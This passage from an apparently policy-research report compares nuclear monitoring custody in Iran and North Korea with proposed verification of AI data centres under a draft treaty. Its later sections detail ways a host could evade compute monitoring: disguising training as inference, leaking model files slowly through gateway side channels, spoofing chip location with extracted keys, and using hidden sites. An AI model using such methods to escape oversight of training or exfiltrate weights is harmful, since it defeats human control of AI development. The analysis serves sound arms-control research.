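| | Sent out at once | Stored for the inspectors | Kept by the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can read the data | Within minutes or days | At the next visit | When the host agrees |
| What they lose if the host stops cooperating | Future data | Future data and anything since the last visit | Future data and perhaps everything the host has kept |
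| First sign of trouble | The signal stops | A broken seal or missing pictures | The same, if inspectors may still service the device |
| What the host reveals | Everything, at once | Everything, after each visit | Nothing until release |

Mixed arrangements are possible. Before 2021, electronic seals in Iran reported their status to inspectors within the nuclear sites, according to the IAEA's quarterly report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). A host could also keep a camera's images in the country and let it send abroad only confirmation that it has power and that its case is closed. The inspecting side would then learn promptly if the camera were removed.

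An encrypted copy held abroad would protect the recordings from a fire or a hostile parliament in the host state. But if only the host has the key, it can make the copy useless by destroying the key. A neutral state could hold the key instead, provided the host trusts that state more than it trusts the inspectors.

### What Iran owed and what it had volunteered

The IAEA's equipment in Iran had two legal bases. The first was Iran's safeguards agreement, a treaty in force since 1974 that binds Iran for as long as it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This agreement mainly concerns nuclear material, and a workshop that makes centrifuge rotors may contain no uranium. The second was the 2015 nuclear deal, which added monitoring of centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, all of which the safeguards agreement covers little or not at all.

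| | Safeguards agreement | 2015 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in June 2022 | About 40 | 27 |
| Other devices | Seals and measuring equipment | Enrichment monitor at Natanz, flow meter at the heavy water plant |
| Nature of the duty | Binding treaty | Political commitment |
| Effect of removal without the IAEA's consent | Breach, which the Board can report to the Security Council | End of the extra monitoring, but not in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement |

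Iran also denied that it was breaking the deal. The United States had withdrawn in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to reduce its own compliance, citing two paragraphs of the deal that it read as allowing this when other parties did not meet their obligations. Britain, France and Germany rejected that reading. Whoever was right, the dispute was about the deal and did not affect the 1974 agreement.

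Iran sometimes described measures as voluntary that the IAEA considered binding. On 15 February 2021 it sent the IAEA a list of "voluntary transparency measures" that it would stop, including the "use of modern technologies" and modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA replied that the code was a legal obligation under the Subsidiary Arrangements, which Iran could not change by itself. The older version required a report only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, so a host that follows it can have a nearly finished plant before inspectors have any chance to propose a camera.

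### The recordings Iran kept

Iran's parliament had passed a law requiring the government to stop the extra measures. Grossi reached a temporary understanding with Iran in Tehran on 21 February 2021. The equipment would keep running for up to three months, and the safeguards agreement would continue to apply in full.

DW's *Iran stops sharing nuclear site footage* reports that Iran had handed over recordings daily and weekly before it began keeping them itself. Iran's atomic energy organisation said the footage would be "deleted forever" if sanctions were not lifted by 21 May, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace.

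Withholding the recordings gave Iran something to bargain with. The IAEA accepted this because the alternative was no recordings at all. A sealed recording has some value even to an agency that cannot open it, because the agency may later get access and fill the gap in its knowledge.

The deadline passed without a deal on sanctions, and on 24 May the two sides extended storage by a month (IAEA, 2021). That month ran out too, and the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, announced that Iran would never hand over the recordings (World Nuclear News, *Iran-IAEA cooperation unclear as 'technical understanding' expires*). But Iran did not carry out its threat to erase them all. In its later reports, the agency treats the arrangement as having lasted until June 2022.

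Preserving the recordings depends on maintaining the equipment as well as on good faith. The agency's equipment had to be serviced every three months, and by September 2021 Grossi was warning that confidence in continuity of knowledge had fallen significantly. On 12 September Iran agreed to let inspectors service the devices and change the memory cards, which would remain in Iran.

A dispute over the workshop at Karaj tested this agreement almost at once. Iran still refused to let inspectors replace the cameras it had removed after the June attack, arguing that the September agreement did not cover a site under criminal investigation. The IAEA called the refusal contrary to the agreed terms, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran does not abide by agreement on monitoring equipment* (2021). Iran allowed the replacements in December but kept custody of the recordings. Arms Control Association's *Iran,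 IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* notes that the agency would receive data from the original cameras only once the nuclear deal was restored.

Karaj had gone about six months without cameras, and some of the earlier data was lost. The agency could not rule out production at the workshop in that time. Under normal custody, the agency would already have had copies of most pictures taken before the attack.

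### The removal of June 2022

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's Board passed a resolution criticising Iran for failing to explain traces of undeclared uranium. In a letter dated the same day, Iran told the agency that equipment "utilized beyond Iran's CSA [safeguards agreement] commitments" would be removed, and asked for inspectors to be present.

The inspectors themselves removed all 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor and the flow meter between 9 and 11 June. They stored the devices and their data at the sites under the agency's seals. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that about 40 cameras installed under the safeguards agreement stayed in place. Iran therefore kept fairly closely to its legal obligations. It also let the agency secure the old recordings, which had not happened at Karaj.

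The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), issued while the monitoring equipment was being removed, said the agency might still be able to check whether Iran's declarations were consistent if the equipment was reinstalled within three or four weeks and the stored data stayed sealed. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association and others urged the two sides to use that time, but the equipment was not reinstalled.

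By November the IAEA had been unable to monitor Iran's production of centrifuges, heavy water and ore concentrate for almost two years. Cameras had been recording for about fifteen months of that time, but Iran held the recordings and the agency had not seen them. If Iran had sent the data to the agency as it was recorded, the unverified period would have been only the five months or so after the equipment was removed, about a quarter as long.

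The loss was also limited, because inspectors still had regular, though no longer daily, access to the enrichment plants and could still weigh the product. The same November report states that they had verified 98.4 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, enriched up to 60 per cent at one Natanz plant. They could only estimate the amount still inside the centrifuges. They knew roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had but were losing track of how many centrifuges it could operate elsewhere.

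In May 2023 Iran allowed new cameras at workshops in Isfahan, but again the agency had no access to the recordings.

### After the strikes of June 2025

Until June 2025, all of Iran's declared enrichment remained under safeguards. Israel attacked on 13 June and the United States on 22 June. The agency stopped its work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

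Unlike the loss in 2022, this one affected the equipment and inspections that the treaty requires. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms on the day of the first attack. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the other 8 kilograms were an estimate. A year later, the agency could not give the size or location of any part of the stock.

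Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, tried to rebuild an arrangement in Cairo on 9 September 2025, when they signed procedures for inspections and for reports on the damaged sites. Iran took no steps to carry out the procedures, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution.

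In February 2026 the agency saw on commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. The images showed the traffic but not what was in the vehicles. A working camera or an intact seal at the tunnel might have answered that question.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency stopped its remaining work. It returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant from 1 to 3 June. It had no access to the other declared facilities, although 13 of the 22, including Bushehr's three units, had escaped damage in 2025. It therefore could not retrieve recordings from any cameras still running elsewhere. A device that needs servicing every three months would have missed five services by December 2026 if nobody had touched it since June 2025.

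The rest of 2026 brought one near-agreement and several refusals. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November, which gives this sequence:

- On 10 June the Board again found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement.
- On 17 June Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum. A final agreement was to settle the fate of the enriched uranium, with dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision as one method. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.
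- Iran gave no access to the Tehran research reactor or a nearby laboratory, despite repeated notices of planned inspections. Neither had been damaged in 2025.
- On 9 September the Board asked Grossi to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly.
- In September and October inspectors carried out their usual work at Bushehr. They also prepared to verify spent fuel that the plant expects to move into dry storage in 2027.

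Iran demanded a new inspection protocol in August, between the collapse of the memorandum and the Board's vote. Grossi moved some way towards this on 27 October, when he told the Security Council that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help with the practical problems at bombed sites. He also welcomed Iran's cooperation over safeguards equipment at the Bushehr power station, which continued while Iran kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium.

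Iran's referral to the Security Council was its first in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. It had little practical effect. At the Board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The most recent statement before December came on 29 November, when Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*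 (2026)).

### Whether an attacked state may suspend monitoring

Iran argues that the attacks made normal safeguards legally untenable and impossible in practice. Grossi answers that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances, though he calls the situation unprecedented and has offered to take account of Iran's safety and security concerns.

Iran's argument is strongest at the bombed sites. Inspectors cannot enter collapsed tunnels, and a report stating where the uranium now lies could help an enemy choose its next target while Trump continues to threaten new strikes. The argument is weaker for the undamaged research reactor in Tehran. Inspections at Bushehr show that such work can take place despite the danger, although attacks hit that site too in 2026. On the first day of the 2025 attacks, Grossi told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but this fell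 short of the condemnation of the United States and Israel that Iran wants.

The timing of a declaration can determine whether inspectors see a plant before they lose access. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and the agency cancelled its first visit when the bombing began. It does not know exactly where the plant is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had still not seen it in November 2026. The agency has no continuity of knowledge to restore at this plant because it never took a first measurement.

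### North Korea in 2002 and 2009

North Korea removed monitoring equipment twice, and both times it went on to separate plutonium for weapons.

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea had frozen its small reactor at Yongbyon and the plant next to it that could extract plutonium from used fuel. IAEA inspectors lived near the site and kept cameras and seals on these facilities and on a pond holding about 8,000 used fuel rods. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme, and fuel oil deliveries promised under the agreement stopped.

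On 12 December 2002 North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. The agency asked for talks, but on 21 December North Korean staff began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras themselves. The inspectors left on 31 December, and on 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

Inspectors reinstalled the equipment in July 2007, after North Korea agreed in talks with five other countries to shut down Yongbyon. This time the agency worked under a special arrangement to monitor the shutdown, since North Korea no longer considered itself bound by the treaty. In September 2008, during a dispute with Washington, North Korea had the seals and cameras removed from the plutonium plant, but allowed them back the following month. North Korea ended all cooperation after the Security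 Council condemned a rocket launch in April 2009. The inspectors removed their seals, switched off the cameras and left on 16 April. North Korea tested a second bomb on 25 May and later said it had finished extracting plutonium from another 8,000 rods by the end of August.

The legal position differed between the two removals. In 2002 North Korea still had a safeguards agreement in force, and the Board found it in further non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In 2009 North Korea could argue that it was ending a voluntary arrangement, but this defence was weak because the Security Council had ordered it in 2006 to return to safeguards, and a voluntary arrangement does not cancel such an order. The legal difference had no visible effect on what North Korea did next, and inspectors have not returned since 2009.

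### What a removal tells the other side

A host may remove a camera to hide something it is about to do, but it may also want to retaliate, gain something to bargain with, or stop a suspected leak. How strongly a removal suggests a secret plan depends on how likely a host without one would be to do the same.

Suppose 1,000 host states are in similar disputes, and 100 of them plan to make weapons material. Suppose also that 80 of those 100 remove the cameras, as do 270 of the other 900, because removal is a common form of protest. Of the 350 states that remove cameras, 80, or 23 per cent, plan to make weapons material. That is more than twice the original 10 per cent, but most of the removals are still protests.

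If 80 planners would break the seal on a pond of used reactor fuel, but only 45 other hosts would, the share of planners among hosts that break it rises to 64 per cent. North Korea said in 2002 that it needed electricity. That explained unsealing the reactor poorly, because the reactor produced very little power, and did not explain unsealing the fuel pond and the plutonium plant at all.

Iran's choices in 2022 were more ambiguous. It acted on the day of the Board's vote and left the other 40 cameras alone, both of which suggested retaliation. But it also removed the cameras in the centrifuge workshops, the ones a state would most want gone if it planned a secret enrichment plant. The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* reports Grossi's warning that Iran could now make centrifuges and send them to unknown places. He did not have evidence that it was doing so.

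When a host state removes monitoring equipment, other governments at least know when to start worrying. This warning is useful only if they are prepared to act on it. In 2002, they knew within hours that North Korea had broken the seals, but it still had time to extract the plutonium.

### Which gaps can be repaired

Whether inspectors can fill a gap in the monitoring record depends mostly on what the equipment was monitoring. Stored material is easier to deal with, because inspectors who knew the starting amount can measure it again and compare. If they find all of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, at the right enrichment, most of the eighteen months without records will matter little for that material. If they find only 380 kilograms, they will have to decide whether the other 61 went to a secret site or lie under rubble, which is much harder to settle after bombing than after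 an ordinary broken seal.

A workshop is harder to account for because it keeps producing during the gap. If Iran's workshops could make parts for up to 200 centrifuges a month, then after five months without cameras there could be up to 1,000 uncounted machines, enough for nearly six of the 174-machine cascades Iran used at Natanz. Counting the machines in declared plants would not help, since any hidden ones would be somewhere else. New cameras would stop the uncertainty from growing but would not reduce it.

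In 2022 the IAEA planned to fill the gaps in its knowledge by checking Iran's production records against the sealed recordings, once it had confirmed that the recordings were complete and accurate. Iran would have to hand over the records and restore the wider access it had ended in 2021. Even if all this went well, the IAEA expected in September 2022 to face "considerable challenges" in confirming the number of centrifuges. By November it said that a new baseline would take a long time to establish and would remain uncertain. It also could not rule out that activity at the sites had changed after the cameras were removed.

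Physical evidence sometimes remains when records are missing. Neutrons slowly change the impurities in a reactor's graphite, so graphite samples can show roughly how much plutonium the reactor has made over its life. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States more than 18,000 pages of operating records and declared just under 40 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors could have checked that figure against graphite samples, but North Korea would not agree in writing to sampling, and the talks failed that December. The samples would not have shown where the plutonium was in any case.

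A host can also destroy physical evidence of its past activity. Inspectors had suspected since 1992 that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. In 1994 it emptied the Yongbyon reactor without letting them select and set aside the fuel rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's early history. After the rods had been mixed up in the pond, no camera installed later could show how much plutonium North Korea had made.

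## What could be installed at AI data centres, and where

Inspectors at an AI data centre would need instruments that make a record while the chips are running, because computer chips keep almost no trace of a finished calculation. A reactor's graphite, by contrast, holds evidence of the plutonium the reactor has made, which inspectors can measure years later.

Such instruments exist mainly as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would restrict training, the process of adjusting billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic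 operations and require inspectors' approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies could still run existing models to answer questions or write code (known as inference).

The draft covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Owners would have to keep these chips in declared facilities, where inspectors would need to check that the chips are still there and are doing only work that the agreement permits or that the host has declared.

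The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned amount of training. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours, so a large site could break the agreement without moving any chips.

### Why a gate is not enough

At a missile plant, every controlled item had to pass a chokepoint where inspectors could measure it. A gate at a data centre could do the same for chips, since someone has to carry them out of the building. But inspectors at the gate could not tell what the chips had computed. A training run produces a file, and someone could send a one-terabyte model out in 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit link, a typical connection at the edge of a data centre. The model could also stay in the building and run on the chips that trained it.

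The same processor can train a banned model and answer customers' questions on the same day, so inspectors have no physical difference to measure, like the 20 centimetres that separated the second stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles.

How closely inspectors need to look depends on what the agreement permits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers several possible checks. Inspectors could try to distinguish training from inference, review training code for new methods, make sure that chips run only approved models, or use software to screen what users ask and what models answer. The 2025 treaty's drafters consider it much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They thought the harder check was less pressing at the time, because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025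 could bring superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) much closer. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors would then need to know what people were using the models for, which reveals much more than whether a site is training.

Going from the outside inwards, inspectors could use six kinds of instrument:

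| Instrument | Are the chips in place? | Is the work permitted? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat sensors | Roughly | A weak clue | How busy the site is |
| Gate for chips | Yes, with thorough searches | No | Deliveries and removals |
| Cameras on the racks | Yes, where they have a view | No | Layout, equipment, staff |
| Tap on outside cables | No | Partly, from what leaves | Fingerprints of traffic, and its timing |
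| Taps between machines | Partly | Yes, if the analysis works | Possibly parts of models and data |
| Functions built into chips | Yes, if secure | Yes, if secure | Possibly location, code and data |

### Power meters, gates and cameras

Data centres already meter their electricity, and large training runs draw a lot of it steadily for long periods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms and rates power monitoring as deployable now for coarse detection. A meter could show that a site was much busier than its owner had declared, and infrared images of its waste heat would give a similar clue. But climate simulations and other heavy computing also draw a lot of power. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

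Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a determined host could also make its training readings resemble inference by accepting lower efficiency. They suggest giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector would confirm that the chips were running an approved model, record their power draw, and compare later readings with that baseline. The host would reveal its code briefly instead of continuously, but would need a new baseline whenever it changed the model.

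*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using power readings to account for computing, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The host would declare every job. Computers that both sides trust would rerun randomly chosen parts of those jobs to check that they are genuine, and analysts would estimate how much power all the declared work should have used. Power use above that estimate would suggest undeclared computing.

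The weakness of power monitoring is measurement error, as it is with plutonium accounting. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, so a site with 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts. If analysts could predict the site's power use to within 2 per cent, the work of about 2,000 chips could go unnoticed. Those chips could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about six days. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend such methods where an agreement can tolerate significant error.

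A sensor on every chip would reduce the error, but the inspecting side would need to make and install a very large number. Detailed readings are also more sensitive than a site's electricity bill, because an attacker can sometimes use a processor's power draw to infer the data it is handling.

Controlling the chips is easier. Scher and Thiergart propose jointly monitored portals modelled on those in START I, and think they could be ready in less than two years because data centres already have fences and cameras. However, a person can carry an AI chip by hand, so guards would have to search bags and toolboxes as well as lorries. Small parts were hard to control at missile plants for the same reason. The problem may be more manageable at data centres, because they do not ship their main product by road.

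A host could smuggle chips out by claiming they had broken. The draft treaty therefore counts a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction. It also requires the host to give 14 days' notice before moving any chip, so that inspectors can watch the transfer.

Inside the building, inspectors could count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras facing the racks to show whether anyone had removed, added or modified equipment. Scher and Thiergart believe that inspectors could start this work immediately if they had access. Baker and colleagues rate both cameras and attempts to classify workloads from their power draw as only supplementary. A camera can show that a chip has stayed in its rack for a year, but not what it computed. Cameras also cannot cover rooms that inspectors do not know about, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking the building's design during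 construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, four include verification functions in chips, and four include separate devices that monitor the chips' work. The two most widely proposed methods are already used in nuclear inspections, and they are better at tracking objects than computations.

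### A gateway on the cables to the outside world

A network tap on the outside cables would record the data leaving the data centre. The obvious objection is that this traffic includes customers' messages and company secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a design that would give the inspecting side evidence about the traffic without giving it the traffic itself.

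1. **Interception.** Networks carry data in small units called packets. Every packet entering or leaving passes through the gateway, which sits just inside the point where the site removes the encryption used on the outside network. Beyond it lies the internal network that distributes traffic to the machines. A large site could share the work among many gateways.

2. **Fingerprinting.** A processor applies a hash function to each group of packets. This is a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short number, here 256 bits long. The same data always give the same number, and changing one character gives a different one. Nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the data.

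3. **Transmission.** The gateway sends these numbers, and nothing else, to the inspecting side over a separate optical fibre. Both sides record the time. The host stores the full data.

4. **Challenge.** Later, the inspecting side picks some fingerprints. For each one, the host must send the original data to a secure checking facility, where computers rerun the declared work and see whether it produces the same fingerprint. The inspecting side learns the result but does not see the data.

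Suppose each fingerprint covers 150 packets, and the site sends one answer of 120 packets followed by another of 70. The first fingerprint covers the whole first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. If inspectors challenge it, the host must submit both users' requests and both answers, and the checking facility must reproduce exactly those 150 packets. If the host had used the chips for something else, it would have no declared job that matched the fingerprint.

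The number of packets per fingerprint is a compromise. One fingerprint per packet would require the inspecting side to store an enormous number of them, while one per month would mean rerunning a month's work for a single challenge.

Very short records would also endanger the host's secrets. A typical model writes by choosing from about 200,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a fingerprint covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the inspecting side could calculate all 200,000 possible fingerprints in advance and look up which token was sent. To make such guessing impractical, Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens together or covering about 100 packets with each fingerprint.

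### How each side checks the gateway

The host needs to check that the line to the inspecting side carries only fingerprints. It can do this with a passive optical splitter, which has no power supply or software and divides the light in a fibre between two outgoing fibres. One goes to the inspecting side and the other gives the host an identical copy of the signal. Because the host has the original data, it can calculate the fingerprints itself and confirm that they match what was sent. Isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent the host from using its fibre to interfere with the inspectors' signal.

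The inspecting side can use splitters too. In the design, its own processor calculates the fingerprints and a device the host controls passes them on. A splitter placed after that device lets the inspecting side check whether the host has changed anything. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to its own number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

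Neither side therefore has to trust the other's processor, which avoids much of the difficulty of certification and authentication. A hidden switch in the inspectors' processor would be of little use if the host could check every fingerprint it produced. The two sides would still have to examine the splitters, isolators and cables, but these are much simpler than a computer.

The host keeps the data, as Iran kept its camera recordings after February 2021, but here the inspecting side already holds fingerprints of the data. If the host later altered a record, it would no longer match its fingerprint. The host could still delete its records or refuse further challenges. The inspecting side would then know which periods the host could no longer account for, but not what had happened in them.

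Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the host of a site with 100,000 chips sending 200 million tokens a second would store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for that amount would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a site. The fingerprints would take up to 200 petabytes more, but far less if each one covered several packets.

The gateway has been designed but not tested. Its main components exist, and stock exchanges use similar taps to record trades, but nobody has shown that the whole system can withstand a hostile state. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

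The design also works only if guards and inspectors make sure that no other cable or transmitter connects the chips to the outside, and if the gateway closes hidden channels that a host could use to get information past the fingerprint check. Both are difficult. The designers estimate that, in the worst case, a fully used site with 200,000 chips could still leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days. That is 2,500 times slower than an open 100-gigabit link, but too fast for an agreement meant to stop a single model from leaving.

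Even a perfect gateway would monitor only what leaves the site, so a host could train a banned model and keep it inside. If the host used the model to serve customers, the answers would pass through the gateway, and reruns of the declared model should fail to reproduce them. If the host used it only for work inside the building, the gateway might record nothing unusual.

### What 3,200 random checks can find

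The inspecting side does not have to challenge every fingerprint. If the host has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, each random check has a 99.9 per cent chance of picking an accurate one. The chance that 3,200 checks all miss the misreported records is 0.999^3200, or about 4 per cent.

Chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 96 per cent

The result hardly depends on the number of records, so a site with ten times the traffic would not need ten times as many checks. The calculation assumes that the host cannot predict or influence which records are checked, that checking a false record always exposes it, and that every packet goes through the gateway.

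It also assumes that the cheating is spread over many records. At the site described above, a one-terabyte model would make up less than a millionth of a year's traffic. If the inspecting side made 3,200 checks across the whole year's traffic, it would have about a 0.25 per cent chance of detecting any part of the model being sent out. If it made 3,200 checks on each day's traffic, the chance would be about 60 per cent. Random checks are better at detecting a host that regularly diverts chips to undeclared work than one that sends out a single forbidden file. The eight canister openings a year at Votkinsk had the same limitation.

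Inspectors could improve their chances by adding checks at suspicious times, such as when traffic rises sharply without a matching rise in declared work. A careful host would respond by sending the file slowly to avoid such a rise.

### Taps and limits between machines

Large training runs split work across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Baker and colleagues propose taps that record a random sample of this traffic between racks, servers or individual chips. Analysts would compare the sample with the traffic the declared job should have produced. Unlike the outside gateway, these taps could provide evidence of a secret training run while it was under way.

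The most comprehensive taps would capture all communication between chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware that carries it, because it is proprietary or shares a package with the AI chip. Inspectors could more easily fit taps between servers or racks, but those would miss whatever the chips exchanged within a server. Specialists still need to work out how to recognise an undeclared job from samples of this traffic when the host is trying to disguise it.

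This traffic can include parts of the model. The host would have to leave it unencrypted or share the key, and both sides would need to trust the computer that analysed it. Baker and colleagues suggest placing a small cluster inside an outer room controlled by the host. The inspecting side would supply and operate the cluster so that it could trust the computers. The host would supervise the cluster's use, block radio signals, and limit what the operators could take out of the room.

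Another approach is to limit network traffic instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart would divide a site into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything outside. Slow connections are enough for text answers, but chips that train a model together normally have to exchange very large updates. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment in person and by camera, without access to any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon.

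The pod needs to send roughly 51 megabytes a second if each of its 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token travels in a 200-byte wrapper. A full update for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at that speed would take about 65 minutes, far too long for ordinary training, which exchanges updates every few seconds. Without the wrappers, inspectors could set the bandwidth limit much lower.

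Some newer training methods exchange updates far less often. Ansari cites one project, INTELLECT-1, that exchanged them only once every 38 minutes, and reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. At the pod's bandwidth limit, sending an update for a model of that size would take less than seven minutes. Such progress in training methods has weakened Scher and Thiergart's case since 2024. Ansari regards limits imposed by outside network equipment as achievable in the near term and limits built into chips as speculative, and found no analysis of which limit would stop advanced training while allowing legitimate work. The draft treaty tries to protect such limits by also restricting research into training across many sites.

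### Functions built into the chips

A chip could in principle report its own location and the work it is doing. Several dozen servers around the world would check its location by sending it coded questions and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from within 750 kilometres. Ansari expects a software version of this method to be feasible soon, and cites an estimate that setting up and running the servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method would show roughly which region a chip was in without a camera in the building. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could make another device answer in its place.

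Checking what a chip has computed is harder. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign certificates stating which code and data had produced a result. These could give inspectors the most precise evidence of any method, since they would not have to infer the computation from power use or network traffic. But the host physically holds the chip, and the inspecting side may not trust the company that made it. If someone found a flaw in the hardware, the owners might have to replace every chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

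The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and power. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary, because they are meant for debugging and the chip's low-level software can access them. More secure meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the meters would reach that level between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

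Scher and Thiergart hoped to save time by putting a separate, simpler processor beside each AI chip. Both would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure that would destroy the chip if someone forced it open. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still listed such devices as lacking working prototypes. The researchers who proposed them had warned that high physical security could take several years.

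Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors could later find, as with IAEA seals, so governments should not wait for hardware that nobody can defeat. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably break into a few chips, but doing the same to thousands would be very expensive. A flaw secretly added at the factory would be more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run.

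### The draft treaty and its fallback

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to move its large groups of chips into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Article VII would require hosts to accept continuous on-site monitoring. A new international technical body would choose the methods and could change them as technology improved. The options include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, functions built into chips, and reruns of declared work.

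The body could also limit how the chips operate, for instance by slowing the connections between them. Sites that do national security work could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The drafters concede that unequal treatment could make the agreement seem unfair.

Article VII's third paragraph requires the operator to switch off a site's chips if the technical body concludes that it cannot be sufficiently sure the site is obeying the rules. Inspectors or approved instruments then continuously verify that the chips stay off. At Votkinsk, a railcar could leave without an X-ray if the inspectors could not repair their machine in time. Under the draft treaty, the host would instead lose the use of its chips when monitoring failed, whoever was at fault.

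Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying what they compute. A power meter that cannot distinguish training from inference can still show whether 100,000 chips are drawing 100 megawatts or almost nothing. But shutting down a site would do serious harm if hospitals, banks or government offices depended on it. The drafters expect that, until better technology exists, sites would probably need either continuous monitoring by people on site or a shutdown. Shutdowns could therefore be common in the first years, and the harm they cause would strongly affect whether states accepted the treaty.

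Another gap in the draft is that the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could apparently block an order to switch off its own chips.

Researchers disagree about whether these measures would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring combined with shutdown technically sufficient at declared sites, because they count on cutting the power whenever monitoring leaves doubt. Baker and colleagues expect hosts to be able to get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, and Scher wrote in June 2026 that verifying how chips are used still required significant research and development. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature.

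They see hidden sites as the weak point because installed equipment can monitor only chips that inspectors have found. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI has located large facilities that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and has traced most of the rest only to their owners. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site of about 5 megawatts, with about 5,000 H100s, could reach the draft treaty's training limit in just over two days.

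## Whether states and companies would accept equipment at AI data centres

A chip that reported its own location would help inspectors find some of the sites that satellites miss. China and the United States have already quarrelled over such chips, even without a treaty, and their dispute is some of the best evidence of how each government regards a foreign device inside AI hardware.

### The H20 dispute

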